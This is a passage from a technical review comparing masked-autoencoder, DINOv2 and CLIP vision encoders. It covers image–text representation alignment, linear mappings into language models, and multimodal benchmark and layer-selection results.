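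Keeping the highest score also inflates the results. A 24-block encoder and a 32-layer language model have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 scores will be high partly by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction from earlier work. The method shuffles the captions many times, finds the highest score each time, and counts only the amount by which the real score exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones. After this correction, image and text networks still agreed on which samples are neighbours. They also agreed on the links of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the samples, so the agreement isn't limited to close neighbours. The agreement weakened steadily as the comparison also required the distances to match.

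A bigger problem is that the score depends on the number of pictures. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for neighbours among up to 15 million images instead of 1,024, and the score for DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles for neighbours, and both networks will find them. Among millions, the image network finds cars in the same pose, while the text network finds captions about the same model of car. Pairs of networks of the same type, such as two language models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. The score between image and text stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues set $k$ to 1% of the collection's size.

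They conclude that image and text networks arrange broad categories similarly but finer details differently. In another test that supports this, they used ImageNet photographs with long generated captions, ranked all pairs of images by similarity in each network, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions of each representation and 0.55 with all of them. Longer captions increased the correlation only up to 100–250 words.

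*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what counts as a high score. On two sets of carefully captioned photographs, separately trained image and text networks scored above 0.3. CLIP's image and text encoders scored lower, at about 0.32 on one set and 0.29 on the other, although CLIP was trained to match images with text. Networks of the same type scored about 0.5. On the Wikipedia pictures, DINOv3 best matched a language model at block 21 of 24, and the final layers never gave the best match.

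Captions are noisy because two people describing the same picture mention different things. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) uses several captions per scene to separate this noise from real disagreement. The observed CKA equals the CKA of the averaged representations multiplied by a reliability factor for each network, which is at most 1. Correcting for these factors changed the ranking of language models. On video clips, a small sentence encoder scored higher than every 7-billion-parameter model before the correction but lower than the Pythia models after it. Rankings of image encoders should be less sensitive to caption noise, since the text factor is the same for all of them when the language model and captions are fixed.

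Few of these results rank image encoders, and even fewer include an MAE. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025), the pretraining method mattered more than the size of the image network, and DINOv2 did best. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) held size and training images fixed and found that a ViT-Base trained on labels with strong augmentation matched text better than DINO did. If image-text agreement mostly reflects categories, an MAE should do badly, because its pooled vectors separate categories poorly.

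### Linear maps from image features to text

A more practical test is to connect the two networks and measure how well the pair works. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo and colleagues (2022) trained a single linear layer to turn the features of a frozen image encoder into input vectors for a frozen language model. This let the language model caption images and answer questions about them. They compared BEiT, which learned from masked images alone, with CLIP and with an encoder trained on labels. All three were about equally good at conveying visual properties, such as whether an animal is large. The two encoders whose training involved language, if only as labels, were better at conveying the exact category, such as hippo or elephant.

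BEiT is a masked image model but not an MAE. Zhang, Yang and Agrawal (2024) tested MAEs in *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models*. They froze an image encoder and a text encoder and trained only a linear layer between them, on 2.2 million image–caption pairs, to bring each image close to its caption. They then measured how often the correct match was among the ten nearest candidates on COCO, searching from image to caption and from caption to image. Most encoders scored between 50% and 75%, with DINOv2 best. The MAEs scored markedly lower than the others. AIM, which also predicts pixels, scored lower with about a billion parameters than DINOv2 did with 86 million.

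Zhang, Yang and Agrawal suggest that pixel prediction concentrates on low-level detail at the expense of meaning. They also found that an encoder's score has a correlation of 0.991 with its k-NN accuracy on ImageNet and 0.847 with its linear-probe accuracy. A few encoders with very low scores on both measures can produce a high correlation by themselves, and the MAEs are the most likely ones to do so. Still, the pattern makes sense, since an MAE's poor pooling would hurt both k-NN and a linear map applied to one pooled vector.

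### The same images, with and without captions

A chat model that answers questions about pictures usually takes in all of an image's patch tokens, which removes the pooling problem. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such models to compare encoders and removed the usual difference in training data. MAEs and encoders trained with DINOv2's and CLIP's methods all learned from the same 2 billion web images, but only the CLIP encoders also had the captions. All three methods were used at sizes from 1 to 5 billion parameters.

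Fan and colleagues then froze each encoder and connected its last layer to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, through a small feedforward network. They trained this network first, then trained it together with the language model on questions about images. The test suite has 16 benchmarks in four groups. The table gives the average for each group and lists two benchmarks from the vision-centred group separately. In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the first, CV-Bench 2D, as a test of counting and spatial relations, and the second, CV-Bench 3D, as a test of depth and distance.

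| Questions about | MAE, 5B, web images | DINOv2 method, 5B, web images | CLIP, 5B, web images and captions | MAE, ViT-Huge, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General content | 70.5 | 74.5 | 72.7 | 64.6 |
| Knowledge | 46.2 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 43.9 |
| Text and charts | 32.7 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 20.6 |
| Vision-centred tasks | 56.6 | 59.8 | 54.8 | 51.7 |
| – counting and relations | 66.7 | 67.8 | 64.2 | 61.2 |
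| – depth and distance | 67.9 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Average of the four groups | 51.5 | 52.8 | 52.5 | 45.2 |

With 5 billion parameters and trained on the same images, the MAE is one point behind CLIP on average. At 1 billion parameters, the gap was 3.1 points. CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion, while the two methods trained without captions kept improving.

General content is the group closest to category recognition, and the MAE ranks last in it among the three large encoders. Captions can't be the main reason, because the DINOv2 encoder was trained without them and beat CLIP. A likelier cause is the pixel objective, or the features it produces in the last block.

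The MAE did best against the DINOv2 method on text-reading tasks, where it led at every size. This may be because a network has to record the strokes of the letters to rebuild the pixels of a street sign, but can ignore them when matching two crops of a photograph. Fan and colleagues report the pattern but do not test this explanation.

Both image-only encoders beat CLIP on counting and depth. The depth scores are noisy, though. CLIP's range from 61.2 to 65.1 across its five sizes, with no trend, and the 1-billion-parameter MAE scored a point below CLIP. Scores on the knowledge questions barely differ between encoders, probably because the language model supplies most of the answer.

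### How much is the data and how much the captions

The MAE released by He and colleagues was trained on ImageNet, with neither captions nor web images, so comparing it with CLIP mixes two differences. In the table above, it is 7.3 points behind the large CLIP on average and 14 points behind on text and charts. Counting repeats, it processed 2.0 billion images, as many as the web-trained MAEs, so the amount of training doesn't explain the gap. Its images were less varied than theirs, and its encoder is about an eighth of the size.

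The 1-billion-parameter web MAE is closer in size to the ImageNet MAE and beats it by 4.0 points on average and 5.9 on text and charts. Fan and colleagues also trained models with DINOv2's method on ImageNet at the same sizes, which gives a cleaner comparison. The web models scored 2.6 points higher at 1 billion parameters and 6.6 points higher at 5 billion, while the ImageNet models' scores hardly changed with size. The ImageNet models processed fewer images in total, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Even so, the effect of the data is several times the one-point gap between the large MAE and CLIP.

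Captions seem to matter most for reading text, but even there the choice of training images had a bigger effect. Fan and colleagues used a small vision-language model to find the 1.3% of web images that show charts, tables or documents, then trained a 2-billion-parameter encoder on only those images with DINOv2's method. They repeated the images until the encoder had processed 2 billion. Its score on text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, compared with 36.1 for a CLIP encoder of the same size trained on all the images. Its average score also rose above CLIP's, 53.7 to 53.0, although its score on general content fell by about two points. They ran this experiment only with DINOv2's method, but an MAE might also gain, since it already does better on text than DINOv2.

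Linear probes on the last layer give similar results for the encoders that people commonly download. SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP are language-supervised encoders trained on billions of image–caption pairs.

| Encoder | ImageNet (%) | Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU) | Depth, NYUv2, last block (RMSE, lower is better) | Depth, NYUv2, four blocks (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-Huge | 76.6 | 33.3 | 0.517 | 0.483 |
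| SigLIP | 86.5 | 36.5 | 0.607 | 0.525 |
| SigLIP 2 | 87.5 | 41.1 | 0.562 | 0.539 |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-G | 86.4 | 38.0 | 0.524 | 0.415 |

The MAE is about ten points behind the language-trained models on categories and moderately behind on segmentation. On depth, it has the lowest error of the four when the probe reads only the last block, despite its much smaller training set. When the probe reads four blocks, MetaCLIP does much better than the MAE, so MetaCLIP's earlier blocks hold depth information that its last block has partly lost. None of the four comes close to DINOv2 on depth, so the MAE's lead is better explained by captions rarely mentioning distances than by the strength of pixel prediction. The encoders also differ in size and training data, and these figures can't separate those effects from the effect of language.

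Classifying images with no labelled examples does depend on language. CLIP does it by checking which class name lies closest to the image in a space that images and text share, and an MAE has no such space. Zhang, Yang and Agrawal added one to DINOv2 afterwards by training a small non-linear layer between it and a strong text encoder on 23 million image-text pairs. The result classified 73.4% of ImageNet images correctly without labelled examples, against 72.7% for a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs. MAEs would probably gain less, since they did worst with the simpler linear layer.

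### Language-supervised encoders also peak early

Bolya and colleagues (2025) report that the best features of the Perception Encoder, a family of language-supervised encoders, are not at the network's output, even though CLIP-type training puts its loss there, which makes a late best layer likely. Odonnat and colleagues cite the paper as evidence against the idea that only autoregressive vision models have their best features in the middle. Bolya and colleagues also trained the encoder further to bring those features to the output, with one version for chat models and another for tasks such as segmentation. This resembles how Alkin and colleagues repaired finished MAEs.

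Liu and colleagues tested the choice of layer inside two chat models, one with a 27-layer SigLIP encoder and one with a 24-layer CLIP encoder. Both normally use the second-last layer, but another layer gave better answers in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The best layer was usually the last one for SigLIP and between layers 20 and 22 for CLIP, where the largest gain was on counting and relations, from 49.9% to 53.2% at layer 20. Most gains were below two points, and picking the best layer after seeing the scores exaggerates them. However, the test is also harder on layers further from the second-last, because it switched layers in finished chat models whose connectors had trained on the second-last layer.

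Fan and colleagues may also have understated what their MAEs encode, because they used only the last block of every encoder. They left each method's recipe unchanged as the networks grew, so if the MAE recipe includes the standard decoder, that decoder is only about 0.5% the size of their largest MAE encoder. The weak-decoder explanation predicts a steep late-layer decline in such a network, so using a block two thirds or three quarters of the way up might close the remaining one-point gap between it and CLIP.
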